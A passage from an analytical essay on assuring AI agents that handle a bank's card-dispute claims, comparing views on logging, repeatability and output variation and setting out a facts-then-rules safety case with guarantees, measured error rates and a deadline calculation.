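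A high score also doesn't mean the decisions are right. Robodebt applied a fixed rule to recorded data and would have scored about 0.83.

Solozobov's stronger point is that better logging can't recover everything. Even with the extensions the paper proposes, agents would supply four of the six kinds of evidence only partially. The model's actual reasoning would remain hidden, and no record would show where the boundary between outcomes lies. Even the partial gains require every agent in the chain to produce suitable records, and an outside supplier may refuse to provide them.

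Mandl and colleagues reply, in effect, that a process seldom needs those things. They start by asking which differences between runs affect later steps, and consider it a mistake to start with whether the outputs are identical. In their example, coding agents add a check on bank account numbers to a payment program. Two agents write different code that passes the same tests, so their results are equivalent for the process. A third uses a software library that isn't on the approved list, so its work is rejected.

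Mandl and colleagues also identify the weak point of this approach. If nobody has specified whether the program should accept lower-case account numbers, one version may accept them and another refuse them, and both will pass. The bank would have the same problem if its policy didn't cover parcels left with a neighbour. They therefore recommend the approach mainly for work that is much easier to check than to do. It is easy to confirm that a courier's record shows a signature, but checking whether an agent was right to disbelieve a customer takes about as long as investigating the claim.

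*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) rejects repeatability as the main aim and opposes Thinking Machines Lab's view that variation between identical requests is a bug to fix. It argues that a language model produces a range of possible answers, and that fixing a single answer per question hides the rare dangerous ones. It prefers a stable range of answers, and a stable meaning when the wording changes.

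There is good evidence that a system can repeat its errors. In March 2026, Simpson and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 ten more attempts at each of seven scenarios it had got wrong, and all 70 answers were wrong. On a smaller scale, the formatting failed all eight times in the set that Khatchadourian excluded.

But Joshi and colleagues' argument is better suited to testing than to deciding claims. In tests, the bank should reword stories and run each case many times to find failures that one run would miss. In live use, a stable 90% success rate for similar claims doesn't help a customer whose claim fails, because she needs a decision that the bank can explain and would make again.

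Mandl and colleagues are right that the dispute system's financial losses can be limited, because a gate can cap them however the agent behaves. But Solozobov is also right that no log can prove why a model disbelieved someone. The facts-then-rules design is the best choice here because the model doesn't make the decision, so the bank doesn't have to depend on the model's reasons. This design gives up some flexibility on unusual claims, but those already go to investigators.

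### The new safety case

The bank's new form records six facts: the complaint (3 values), delivery to the right address by the agreed date (3), a reply from the merchant (2), a signed statement from the customer (2), an earlier refund (3) and an amount above $500 (2). Each of the 216 possible cases ends in "credit", "investigate" or "propose denial", and an investigator decides every proposed denial. The bank can compare the 108 pairs of cases that differ only in the signed statement and confirm that a missing statement never turns a credit into a proposed denial.

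Suppose in a trial the rules credit 700 of the 1,200 daily claims, for about $49,000 in total, and send the other 500, including 200 proposed denials, to investigators. Each case now takes 20 minutes instead of 15 because the investigators have to compare the agent's facts with the documents. But they handle fewer cases, so the work needs 28 people instead of 50.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Kind of support |
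|---|---|---|---|
| The questions and rules comply with Regulation Z | Lawyers have read all of them | Legal opinion on this release | Expert judgement |
| Software never denies a claim | No case ends in a denial, and no program can send a denial letter | List of 216 outcomes and account permissions | Guarantee |
| The rules credit at most $500 a claim and $60,000 in 24 hours | A gate checks each credit and the running total | Code review, and tests with simultaneous requests and restarts | Guarantee |
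| Every claim is settled by the legal deadline | A separate timer credits any claim still open five days before | Tests on all statement dates, and a daily check that the timer ran | Guarantee while the timer works |
| Wrong facts change the outcome in under 3.5% of claims | Experts compared a random sample with the documents | 12 of 600 files | Measurement |
| Rewording the story changes the outcome in under 4% of claims | The bank reran reworded stories | 10 of 500 stories | Measurement |
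| The bank can reconstruct any decision | It stores the documents, model responses, facts and rule version | Nightly replay of 200 decisions | Record |
| Investigators catch most wrong facts before a denial | Each fact links to its source | 54 of 60 planted errors | Measurement |

Two of the guarantees can conflict. If a backlog leaves many claims open near their deadlines, the timer may have to issue more than $60,000 in credits in a day. If the gate blocked those credits, the bank would break the law to stay within its own limit. The limit therefore covers only credits that the rules start, and the timer's credits count toward a separate total that alerts a manager.

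The timer also can't simply count to 85 days. The deadline is

$$\min(\text{end of the second complete billing cycle},\ \text{date received} + 90 \text{ days}).$$

With 30-day cycles, a complaint that arrives one day before a cycle ends must be settled within about 61 days. An 85-day timer would expire more than three weeks after that deadline.

The new case should also state how many customers may still be wrongly refused. If 2% of the 200 denials proposed each day rest on a wrong fact, as in the sample of files, that is four a day. If investigators catch nine in ten, as they did with the planted errors, about 0.4 a day get through, or 146 a year. The old evidence allowed for up to two wrong denials a day, but that was an upper limit, while the new figure is an estimate. To compare them fairly, the bank has to give 300 of the new denials a second review as well.
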